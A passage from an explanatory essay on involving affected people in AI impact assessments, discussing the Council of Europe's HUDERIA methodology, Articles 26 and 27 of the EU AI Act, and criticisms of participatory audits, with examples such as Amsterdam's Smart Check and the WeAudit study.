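The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a way to assess an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its users first analyse the risks, then involve the people concerned, assess the impacts in detail and plan how to reduce them. They repeat the review as the system or its surroundings change.

The part on engagement has five steps:

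1. Identify who might be affected, especially people who are vulnerable or have little influence over the system.
2. Consider how the team's own backgrounds limit what it can see.
3. Decide what the engagement is for.
4. Choose a method that suits the people involved, including those who are hard to reach.
5. Carry it out and keep a record.

This is sensible advice, but HUDERIA is not legally binding, and even organisations that use it can decide to skip the engagement. When the Council of Europe published the document in April, it had not yet written the detailed materials for this part.

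The order of the work could also weaken engagement. HUDERIA includes a set of "zero questions", such as whether an existing method would solve the problem better than AI. Amsterdam's welfare clients raised much the same issue. But these questions belong to the first stage, so a team that follows the usual order could decide to build a system before speaking to anyone affected. HUDERIA lets users change the order, and they should do so for a system like Smart Check.

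Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness, including the bank, must do the same. Both must describe how they will use the system, the groups it is likely to affect, the possible harms, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must also notify the regulator of the results and update the assessment when the facts change.

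The bank could write all of this without speaking to any applicants. The Act's introduction suggests only that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed that organisations do so as far as possible and allow six weeks for replies, but the final law left this out.

| Procedure | What it requires | What it only encourages |
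|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | Nothing | Involving affected people in the assessment and its follow-up |
| AI Act, Article 27 | An assessment that names the affected groups and the likely harms | Involving their representatives |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Telling people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, and telling workers before using one at work | – |

EU law therefore requires organisations to inform people but not to consult them. Articles 26 and 27 are due to apply from December 2027, as are the Act's other duties for these systems.

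### Criticisms of participation

Many critics regard participation as cosmetic, because an organisation can hold meetings and then do what it had already planned. *FairFare* (2025), which describes a tool that helps labour organisers collect drivers' pay data, notes that participatory audits often give people little say in the design and lead to little change. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessments could protect AI companies more than the public.

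The best approach is for an organisation to settle in advance what participants can change, and then publish their objections with its answers. This would not have changed Amsterdam's decision, but the city would have had to explain publicly why it was going ahead despite its clients' objections. An organisation that is not willing to change anything should say that it is only informing people, and not ask them to attend meetings.

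Another complaint is that a panel cannot represent everyone. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients and a council of 15. Even if the city had chosen 15 recipients at random, a group making up 5% of the total would have had a 46% chance (0.95^15) of being left out. In practice, volunteers tend to have more time and stronger views than the rest.

This would be a serious flaw if auditors used panels to measure how common a problem is. Auditors can instead use panels to find out what to measure, then test each suggestion on the full records. They should not put suggestions to a vote first. In the *WeAudit* study, 84 online workers checked the students' reports. In a few cases, most of the workers could not understand a harm that everyone on the research team understood. Deng and colleagues suspect that some of these reports came from members of minority groups that had few members among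 the workers.

Panels that reflect public values may also lack technical knowledge. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, point out that people with this knowledge often have interests that differ from the public's, while those who best represent the public often cannot write workable rules. They add that democratic control tends to slow decisions. The Uber audit got around the lack of technical knowledge by having the drivers choose the questions and the researchers write the code. Delay matters most in an emergency, so if an alarm suggests that the loan model is harming people, the bank should switch it off first and then consult the panel about the repair.

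Taking part can also wear people out. Community groups may have to collect data and attend meetings for one research project after another, and testers may have to read or invent abusive material. Payment helps, but it has to cover all the work. The students in the *WeAudit* study tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, so a fee per report would have left most of their work unpaid. Some students preferred commenting on other people's reports to searching for faults, which suggests that auditors should offer smaller tasks as well. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project with educators in Hawaiʻi, involves a community in designing the audit tools, which could make them less of a burden to use.

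The conflict with confidentiality is harder to resolve. The bank can ask panel members to sign a confidentiality agreement before they see the vendor's test results, but then they cannot discuss those results with the people they represent. Panel members can usually avoid this problem because they do not need the confidential material. Applicants can choose criteria, submit test cases and describe how a refusal affected them without seeing the model's weights. The Uber drivers relied on records that the law entitled them to see. If a decision depends on confidential material, the panel could choose its own expert to read it and report whether the bank's account of it is true, though the panel would have to trust that expert.
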